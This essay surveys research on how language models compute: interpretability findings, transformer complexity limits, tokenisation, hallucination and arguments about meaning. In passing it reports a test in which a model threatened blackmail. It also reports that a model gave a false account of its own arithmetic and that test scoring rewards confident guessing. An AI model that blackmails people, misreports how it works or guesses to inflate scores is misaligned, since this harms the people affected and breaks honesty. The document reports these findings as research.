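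For 36 + 59, the researchers found two routes working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and has in effect memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gave. The last-digit feature was also active when the model gave the year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, which requires adding 36 to 1959, again a 6 and a 9, to get 1995.

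When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This description was wrong, and presumably came from the many explanations of addition in its training text. This is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of how it works.

Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in several open models, including versions of Llama 3, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). The models relied mainly on a small share of their neurons, most of which followed simple rules. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might respond because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another because it is even. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its rule more likely, and 158 fits more of the rules than any other number. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules fitted a particular prompt, accuracy fell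 much further than when they switched off other neurons. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of sums.

Nikankin's and Anthropic's findings are much alike. In both, the model combines a rough estimate with other partial clues, none of which is enough by itself. Yet a sceptic can quote Nikankin's phrase as evidence that models only fake arithmetic, and an enthusiast can quote Anthropic's two routes as evidence that they calculate. The small network described earlier, which learned to add on circles, found a single exact method that worked for every pair of numbers it could receive. By contrast, a set of rules that works for two- and three-digit numbers gives little reason to expect correct answers with twenty digits.

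Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes.

### Choosing a word before reaching it

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes before it began writing a line of verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for another candidate, "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written "His". The model writes one token at a time, and the researchers had expected it to compose the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

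The researchers then suppressed "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the line ended in "green", although this ruined the rhyme. The same kind of insertion worked in about 70 percent of the couplets they tried. "Next-token prediction" still describes the model's output step, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the model considers only the next word.

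In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), another Anthropic team studied how a model decides where to start a new line when it continues text with a fixed line width. Suppose earlier lines are at most 50 characters long, the current line has 44, and the next word is "painting". Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 53 characters, so the model should start a new line. Because the model reads tokens rather than characters, it has to learn how long each token is, keep a running count of characters, infer the width from the earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

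Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line. A network could use a separate direction in its activity for each possible count, but a line of 100 characters would then need 100 directions. It could instead use one direction and let the value rise with the count, but networks cannot distinguish values that finely. Claude 3.5 Haiku places the counts along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. To compare the current count with the line width, it rotates the curve for one against the curve for the other. The method is a real calculation but not a perfectly reliable one, since the researchers could throw off the count by inserting certain irrelevant characters.

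### Words a model holds without writing them

In July 2026, Anthropic published a much broader study. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for words that a model is ready to say whether or not it says them. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers calculated how a small change in a token's vector at a given layer would change the vectors at the last layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand pieces of text:

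J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the vector for token t at some layer, h_final(t′) is the last-layer vector for the same or a later token, and E is the average. Multiplying a vector by J and then applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change like J. They call the small set of word patterns active at any moment the J-space.

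One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The prompt doesn't contain the word "spider", but the lens showed "spider" partway through the network, and the model answered 8. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left the rest of the activity alone, the model answered 6. They tried such swaps on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step. The answer that fit the swapped-in concept ranked first in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

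Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the "spider" pattern simply contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the earlier findings about rhyme and arithmetic with their new tool. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before the model began writing "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths of Claude Opus 4.5. The model evidently does the steps in order, but it could still use a bag of heuristics to do each one.

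The paper also reports results that give enthusiasts less support. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results for the character count were similar. Numbers did not appear in the lens while the model was breaking lines, and changing them did not affect where it broke them. They appeared when the researchers asked for the length of the line, and the swap then changed the answer from 46 to 65.

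Gurnee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model does is automatic and bypasses the J-space. When they removed the ten strongest word patterns at each token, accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell sharply, and it fell almost to zero in the heaviest version of the removal. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and extract facts from a passage about as well as before. At most points in ordinary text, its predictions changed much less than on the multi-step questions.

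The study borrows from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised systems at once, and that this information is what we can consciously report. To test for something similar, the researchers swapped one concept for another in prompts that asked different things about it, such as a country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Country names worked best and number words worst.

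They list many limitations. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, some of its lists make no sense to a human reader, and it does not show how concepts relate to one another. They do not know how information enters the J-space, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In it, Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and now heads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he repeated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and he thinks the lens is a useful but rough approximation to it. He doubts some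 of the finer claims about the memory's structure. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer worked about equally well, which weakens the control against smuggled answers for that model, though he still considers the smuggling explanation unlikely.

The results are evidence against the idea that the model looks only one word ahead. They do not show that it has stopped being a word predictor, because the lens finds patterns by their effect on words the model might write. The steps the model leaves unwritten seem to be useful partly because it could write them.

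### From the papers to the public

The public usually learns of findings like these through someone else's summary. In August 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng described Othello-GPT in his newsletter, The Batch, and concluded that language models build complex enough models of the world to understand it to some extent. Li and colleagues had ended their paper by hoping that someone would look for similar representations in models trained on ordinary language. Othello-GPT was trained on game moves rather than sentences, so it supports Ng's conclusion only by showing that this kind of training can produce an internal model.

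In November 2024, MIT News overstated the taxi study's findings in the other direction by claiming in a headline that generative AI "doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world". Vafa told its reporter that closing 1 percent of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. That is a striking failure, but the networks that failed had learned only from taxi directions, and an Othello network in the same study passed. The headline covers systems that the researchers did not test. The university was also reporting on its own researchers' work, which is a smaller version of the conflict of interest a company has when it studies its own product.

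Alexander used the line-break study in his essay against "just a next-token predictor". He picked it because a line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction in the strictest sense, but the network does not do it by looking up which token usually follows the last. The study supports him on that point. He calls his explanation of the geometry half-hearted and notes that one team at Anthropic produces most of the field's headline results. The example has since become less useful for arguing that models think, because the 2026 paper found that line breaking is one of the tasks Claude does without its J-space.

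*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its 2026 paper, describes a product the company sells. It reports that swapping "France" for "China" in four prompts produced "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan", and presents this as evidence that four different computations read the same representation. The example is real, but countries were the category that worked best, and the post leaves out the figure of 76 in 192. A reader would reasonably assume that such swaps nearly always work.

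The post differs from the paper in smaller ways too. It says the researchers tried deleting the J-space "entirely", then explains that they removed its most active contents. In the paper, they removed ten patterns per token in certain layers and spared the words the model was about to output. The post also reports that when Claude fails to suppress a thought, "damn" appears in its J-space, as though the model were recognising its own lapse. Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation speculative. They have not shown that the failure causes the word to appear, and the instruction to suppress the thought might cause it instead.

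Anthropic's post says that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences, and it links to the full paper, the code and outside commentary. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) says that the J-space satisfies all five of the workspace's functional properties. The paper says this too, but adds that the J-space shares only some of the architecture of a workspace in the brain. In *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, Forrest and Caravello discuss what the discovery could mean for AI safety. Hugging Face's *J-Space* says that the work shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

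In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness write that the findings point strongly away from the idea of "stochastic parrots" that can only regurgitate learned associations. This is a fair reading of the swaps, which changed the model's answers through a step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The four also say the case for a global workspace is not conclusive. Dehaene and Naccache are enthusiastic about the paper, but they helped create the theory it supports, and Anthropic revised the study partly in response to their questions.

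Anthropic's claims about Claude therefore warrant more caution than its general method. Anyone can run the published code on an open model, as Nanda did. For Claude, outsiders mostly rely on Anthropic's own measurements, and the company benefits when people find Claude's inner workings impressive. Anthropic also reported that the model misdescribes its own arithmetic, and that deleting the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" led a model to threaten blackmail in a test, though it may benefit less from these findings.

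### What a single case can refute

The claim that a next-token predictor never does more than match surface patterns covers every case, so one verified exception refutes it. Othello-GPT is such an exception, because the edited boards included positions that its training data could not contain. The spider swap is strong evidence of another, in a commercial chatbot. A critic can rescue the claim by counting an internal board as a surface pattern, but then "surface pattern" is too broad to rule out any ability.

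Some critics make a different claim, that models *usually* match surface patterns, and a handful of exceptions can't refute it. Testing that claim would require a count of how often models match surface patterns and how often they do something more. The studies don't provide one, because researchers choose prompts on which they expect to find something and publish the ones they can explain. The closest evidence comes from removing J-space patterns while a model processes ordinary text, which suggests that most predictions don't need the machinery behind the spider answer. This gives the sceptic some support, but automatic processing isn't necessarily shallow. Continuing a Spanish passage requires a good deal of grammar, and deciding where to break a line requires a calculation.

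These cases also do not settle whether a model understands what it is doing. Othello-GPT did well on the impossible boards, which is evidence of understanding if understanding a board means applying its rules to positions nobody has seen. The taxi networks did not understand New York if that requires getting around a closed street, even though a driver could have made nearly every turn they proposed before the closure.

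## Low-level descriptions that do predict limits

A low-level description predicts a machine's limits only if it is specific enough to rule something out before anyone runs the test, as "eight bits" was for the pocket calculator. A critic who attributes a chatbot's miscounted letters to statistics is explaining the mistake after it happened.

Researchers have derived much better predictions from how language models work and how developers train them. Some still hold for recent models, some hold only for models that answer immediately, and one well-known derivation fails.

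### One pass through the network

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. GPT-3, for example, had 96. So a longer question gives the network more text to process, but no more rounds of calculation to work out the answer.

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. The circuits may get wider, within limits, and may also use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of the inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the numbers inside them are not unrealistically precise.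 The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small group of gates. The number of layers is fixed, so the circuit's depth is too.

TC⁰ includes sorting, multiplication and division, so this result does not show that a transformer cannot multiply. TC⁰ probably excludes problems that have to be solved step by step. Suppose that five different coins lie under five cups, and someone reads out a long list of rearrangements of the cups. The task is to decide whether every coin ends up where it started. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the previous ones, and their order matters. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the mathematical form of this problem as an example of something simple that transformers probably cannot do in one pass.

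"Probably" is necessary because nobody has proved that the cups problem lies outside TC⁰. As far as anyone has proved, TC⁰ might even contain every problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical method, although few theorists expect this. A few problems are known to lie outside TC⁰, such as calculating the permanent of a matrix, which means adding up a product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column.

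The result also concerns a single network that must handle inputs of every length, but real inputs have a maximum length. A network could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, halving the list each round. A list of 262,144 rearrangements, about as many tokens as some current models can read at once, would take 18 rounds. A network with 96 layers has enough layers to do this in principle, though it might never learn the method in training.

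Strobl and colleagues reply that some theoretical limits do seem to show up at modest lengths. Their example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. In one study, small transformers failed to learn parity even for strings of 2 to 50 symbols. But the theoretical limit depends on the kind of transformer. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers of certain kinds cannot recognise parity, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed one that can. Both results are correct because they make different assumptions about attention and about how the network represents positions, so any claim about such a limit should specify which transformers it covers.

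### Writing out the steps

The limit on one pass disappears if the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. With the cups, the model can write down the order of the coins after each rearrangement. A single pass can produce each new line because the line depends only on the previous one and the next rearrangement. For parity, the model can keep a running record of whether the count is odd or even.

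Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Here n is the length of the input, and CoT(t) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens before its answer. TIME(t) is the set of such problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The right-hand side leaves out some logarithmic factors. So transformers that write t tokens can solve any of these problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, but none that would take the machine much more than t² + n² steps.

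A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape. A transformer has no such tape, but its own text can record every move of the machine. To determine which symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the current position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

| Tokens written first, for an input of length n | What the idealised transformer can do |
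|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Follow the cups, and anything else that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| About n² | Also find out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer program can compute |

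The second row improves on the 2023 paper, which placed short chains in a slightly larger class. In theory, then, a few words of reasoning before the answer add almost nothing to what the model can compute. To add more, the chain has to grow with the length of the problem.

These results are about what suitable weights could do, given idealised attention and some small changes to the standard design. They don't show that training will find such weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

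The limit is still useful for understanding current chatbots. Millière and Buckner describe such problems as beyond transformers unless developers change the architecture or the way they run the model. Developers have changed how they run it, and most language models now write intermediate steps. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, are trained to write long chains of these steps before they reply. A transformer cannot follow a long sequence of changes if it has to answer immediately, but this limit does not carry over to a model that can write notes first. It is still unclear how closely the theory matches trained models, a question that Kolaitis and Sengupta call a central challenge for the field.

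### Tokens, digits and letters

Splitting text into tokens produces more ordinary limits. GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics", and GPT-3 received 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this explains much of why language models have struggled with arithmetic on longer numbers. To add 940 and 941 on paper, we line up the hundreds, tens and units. GPT-3 had to learn which digits each token contained before it could do anything similar.

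This explanation also suggests a remedy to try, which "it's just matrix multiplication" does not. If the errors come from how numbers are split into tokens, splitting them differently should change the errors. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, gave every digit its own token.

Tokenisation similarly makes it hard, but not impossible, for a model to count the "r"s in "strawberry", because the model receives the word in pieces rather than as separate letters. It can still learn how its tokens are spelled from the dictionaries, rhymes and typing errors on the web. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8 percent correctly and GPT-4 99.9 percent. A model that first writes out the word letter by letter can then count with a running tally, as it can for parity.

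Some recent models that write out their steps handle letters well. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, the non-word "choosed" becomes "fkrrvhg". The test used seven-letter words and every shift from 1 to 25, and the models were told to work step by step. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, decoded 98.4 percent of the words on its highest setting. GPT-4o decoded 79.5 percent, the largest Llama 3.1 model 44.2 percent, and the smallest 0.8 percent. All four read tokens rather than letters, so tokenisation alone does not determine how well a model works with letters.

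### Likely answers and unlikely ones

McCoy and colleagues used the same cipher in *Embers of Autoregression* to test a prediction from the training objective. They compare their method to a biologist using what they know about how a species feeds to predict its memory. Birds that bury seeds and return for them months later need a good memory for places. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do remember places better than their relatives the scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds.

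For language models, the corresponding fact is that pretraining rewards them for predicting internet text. McCoy and colleagues predicted that this would affect even tasks with one correct answer, where the likelihood of the answer should make no difference. They wrote the argument with Bayes' rule. To choose the most probable output for a given input, a model should maximise

P(input | output) × P(output)

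The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. A message in cipher has only one correct decoding, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence and the second should make no difference. But a neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose the correct decoding is an odd sentence, and a similar but wrong sentence occurs 2,000 times as often in ordinary text. The network judges the fit of the correct one at 0.95 and of the wrong one at 0.001. The products, in proportion, are 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and 0.001 × 2,000 = 2, so the network prefers the wrong sentence. If the correct sentence were the common one, the same small uncertainty would do no harm. (McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models actually carry out this multiplication, only that they should behave roughly as if they did.)

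They then made sentences of three kinds. The likely ones came from a news service. For the second set they replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and for the third they also shuffled the word order. GPT-4 got these results:

| Task | What differed | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
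| Encode with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The model's errors also leaned toward more common text, as the theory predicts. Given an odd sentence about "Annathon" and "Copyright Users", it wrote "Annabeth" and "Prophetic Users". In one test it correctly counted 30 letters, but it also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is the more common number in text. It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but went wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. When decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 12 places, which is over 100 times rarer online than a shift of 13, it turned a remark about planning into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

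This is good evidence because a rival explanation, that the model has learned the rule as a person would, predicts a different result. A person who has learned to move each letter back 13 places can do it just as well for strange sentences, and can easily switch to 12. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the study as an analysis at Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves. "Predicting the next word" is informative here only because McCoy and colleagues worked out which answers should be less accurate. They claimed that some examples are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them.

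That caution proved justified a year later, when McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. It decoded 92 percent of the messages with the most likely answers and 47 percent of those with the least likely, so its worst result was close to GPT-4's best. Rare versions of the simpler tasks no longer caused much trouble. The model scored 99.9 percent at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, which earlier models did badly, and 100 percent at forming them from the first.

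The old pattern reappeared on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On shift ciphers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the answer was unlikely. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning for unlikely answers, even on tasks it mostly got right.

Chen and colleagues found that o3-mini averaged 98.4 percent across all 25 shifts, which suggests that rare shifts are hardly any harder than common ones for a 2025 reasoning model. But they tested only words from the most likely group, so o3-mini may still do worse on unlikely answers. McCoy and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by letting the model run code. A three-line program decodes nonsense as easily as ordinary text, and many current chatbots can write and run one. A 2023 claim that next-word predictors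 cannot decode ciphers would have been wrong within about a year. But the narrower prediction, about which messages models would decode wrongly more often, held for o1 as well.

### Why models guess

A second prediction from the training objective is that models will make confident mistakes, usually called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, explains these as ordinary statistical errors. Its main example is birthdays. A network can't work out an obscure person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it has to have read the date. The share of birthdays that the training text mentions exactly once gives an estimate of the share that it doesn't mention at all. If one birthday in five appears only once, Kalai and his co-authors expect a base model to get at least one in five wrong.

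This description is specific enough to predict errors about arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts, and few errors in spelling, where examples are plentiful and follow patterns. It applies to a base model that has to produce some answer. A system could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", so the paper does not conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

Its other half explains why post-training hasn't removed the problem. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 percent sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. The paper proposes telling the model that it will lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and guessing raises the average score only if the model is more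 than 75 percent sure. A model that is 50 percent sure would lose an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point by guessing.

OpenAI published a comparison of two of its 2025 models alongside the paper. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini almost never declined to answer, and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52 percent of the questions, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. By accuracy, the usual score, o4-mini is the better model. The comparison fits the argument about scoring, though OpenAI has an interest in people blaming the tests rather than its models.

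### The plain statistical description

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the word "statistics" more directly. He points out in his online notebook on transformers that attention is a form of kernel smoothing, which statisticians have used since the 1960s. Kernel smoothing can estimate the price of a house by averaging the prices of houses already sold, with more weight on similar houses. Kolaitis and Sengupta's definition of attention is also a weighted average, taken over tokens, in which better matches get more weight.

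Shalizi also describes a language model as a Markov model, in which the next step depends only on a fixed number of preceding steps. For a transformer, that number is the size of its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. This implies that if a conversation outgrows the window, nothing in the lost part can affect the reply, however important it was. The limit still applies to current transformers, so developers write software that summarises or searches old messages and copies the results back into the window.

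Calling a language model a "Markov model" rules out very little when its window holds hundreds of thousands of tokens, because any program that reads a long document and answers questions about it would qualify. Shalizi does not dismiss the technology, though he describes it this way. He observes that one person may shrug and say it is only kernel smoothing, while another is amazed that kernel smoothing can do all this. He has also suggested giving the same enormous training text to a much simpler predictor, based on a data compression method that looks for repeated phrases. If the simple predictor did nearly as well, the sceptics would have a strong case. If it did much worse, the gap would measure what the network adds.

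Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind made a related comparison in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024). He wrote a large set of simple rules based on counts in the training text, such as which word most often follows the last three words, or follows a similar sequence with one word ignored. He then checked how often at least one rule's top prediction matched a transformer's. This happened 79 percent of the time for a network trained on simple children's stories and 68 percent of the time for one trained on Wikipedia.

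These figures are better support for the phrase "just statistics" than most people who use it could offer. However, the method picks the best-fitting rule after seeing the network's prediction, and does not say beforehand which rule will apply. At 68 percent agreement, some 160 tokens in a 500-token answer about Wikipedia topics would match no rule, and these could include the name or number the reader wanted. Nguyen's networks were small, but Anthropic's evidence that most of Claude's predictions in ordinary text don't depend on unspoken reasoning steps points in a similar direction.

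### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a much more sweeping derivation in talks he gave in 2023. Let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1 percent and n = 500, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent. LeCun concluded that systems that write one token after another are doomed to fail on long answers, and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

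The formula holds only if every token has the same chance of error, e, independent of the others. In most text, nearly all the risk of error comes from a few tokens. If 10 of the 500 tokens involve a decision, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and the rest are safe, the answer is correct about 90 percent of the time. Errors also cluster. A model that misreads one question in ten and handles the rest perfectly is right 90 percent of the time, however long its answers are.

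The formula also treats every departure from the correct path as permanent. LeCun's definition of e makes this true in a sense, because a slip that the model can still repair hasn't taken the answer outside the set of correct ones. But e is then the rate of slips that the model doesn't correct, which can be much lower than the rate of all slips. Suppose a model slips on 1 percent of its tokens and later corrects 99 slips out of 100. Then e is 0.01 percent, and a 500-token answer succeeds 95 percent of the time. A chatbot cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last line was wrong and continue from there. A reasoning model does this in text that the user need not read.

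Evidence from 2025 models goes against the formula. OpenAI's o3-mini has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons before answering. On Chen and colleagues' ciphers, with the plain step-by-step prompt, it scored 93.6, 97.4 and 98.4 percent at these settings. If each extra token carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, more reasoning should have lowered the score.

LeCun's arithmetic does describe long chains in which every step counts and nothing gets checked. Suppose a model tracks whether the number of heads is odd or even over 500 coin tosses and slips at 1 percent of the steps. Two slips cancel out, so it does better than the 0.7 percent the formula gives, but its final answer is still right only about half the time, no better than guessing. To be right nine times in ten without any checking, it could make only about one slip in 5,000 steps. We can use the formula to work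 out how reliable each step has to be, but not how reliable the steps are.

LeCun also made a testable prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He described someone pushing a table with an object on it. Everybody knows that the object moves with the table, but he believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. He concluded that a language model would never learn it from text, not even a "GPT-5000". In spring 2023, people put the question to GPT-4 and it answered correctly. Current chatbots do so routinely.

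Unlike most people who say "it's just statistics", LeCun gave a specific reason and committed himself before the test, but his premise about text was wrong. Few writers state the rule, but many mention trays carried by waiters or luggage on a moving train, and learning what happens to the things on top helps a model predict such passages. The result doesn't refute his wider view that machines need more than text to cope with the physical world, since describing what happens to objects is much easier than handling them. His example is also famous now, so a model may have been trained on text that contains the answer. A case with a different outcome, such as someone whipping a tablecloth out from under the plates, would be a better test.

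## Stronger arguments for the sceptical view

LeCun's prediction about the table failed, but he had given a reason why language models would lack a particular ability. Other sceptics also give reasons that do not depend on the word "just". The level-of-description objection applies only to people who offer no support for their general premise, so anyone who disagrees with these sceptics has to examine their reasons. Some of them predict failures that a tester could look for, while others deny only that a model understands its words, or that its words mean anything.

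### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the sounds of speech. Meaning connects those forms to something outside language, and they define it as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use expressions. M contains every pair of an expression and an intent that the expression can evoke. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out what the speaker wants done, and to which window.

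The argument has three premises:

1. To learn meaning, a system has to learn which expressions go with which intents, and these concern things outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives the expressions but never the intents or the things.
3. Nobody can work out the missing half of the pairs from the expressions alone.

To support the third premise, they mention Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television but did not learn German from it. They also borrow Stevan Harnad's point that someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn what the words mean from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

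Their best-known illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus has no idea what ropes or coconuts are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to messages with similar wording. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here.

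The chimpanzees described earlier, who choose the next word for a trillion years, are in much the same position as the octopus, yet we are meant to expect them to learn about the world. Neither story provides evidence for its imagined outcome.

### How the prediction turned out

Bender and Koller meant the argument to apply to ability as well as meaning. They expected a system trained only on form to fail any sufficiently sensitive test, and they tried GPT-2 on two problems. Its advice on fighting a bear with sticks included punching the bear with one and then running to the store. In five attempts at continuing "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

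The arithmetic prediction failed the same year. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay on the debate, the blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of the prompts to GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, and it got the arithmetic right. One likely reason is that arithmetic is unusually easy to learn from text alone, because the answer to a sum is also text and written sums show how the numerals relate to one another.

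GPT-3 also gave reasonable advice about the bear, but only after Branwen had carefully reworked the prompt. The essayist thinks this partly supports Bender and Koller, since a helpful friend would not need such a carefully worded request, and recalling park-service guidance is very different from inventing a weapon.

However, GPT-2's wrong answers were weaker evidence than they looked. A base model continues a passage as a web page might, and a character in a story may well get a sum wrong. The essay compares this with BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, whose top two guesses for "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". Text contains many odd and false statements, because writers rarely state the obvious ("pigs walk"), so a model may have learned more than its most likely continuation shows.

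Bender answered critics by saying that the story was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, whether or not the octopus fools A. The general claim is only that *some* test would expose a system trained on form, and no list of passed tests can refute that. In 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), what to conclude if a statistical system passed it. She replied that "the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Later systems scored over 90 percent on it while failing other tests of understanding, which supports her reply, but a sceptic who gives the same reply after every success is no longer making predictions.

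The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller exempt models whose training includes more than text prediction. They suggest that photographs, or conversations with a record of whether each one succeeded, could supply some of the missing connection. People's ratings of a chatbot's answers are roughly that kind of record, and many current chatbots have also learned from pictures. So even if the argument is sound, it applies to a base model trained on text alone, and a chatbot's makers can say that their product has had some of the right kind of input.

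Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, questions the argument for base models too. He says it tacitly assumes that syntax by itself is neither the same as meaning nor enough to produce it, which he regards as an empirical claim that may be false. He also distinguishes inferential meaning, which consists of relations between expressions (as when "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle"), from referential meaning, which connects words to things. He finds it odd to deny that language models have inferential meaning, since they do well on tests of implication and synonymy and are generally too small to have memorised their training text.

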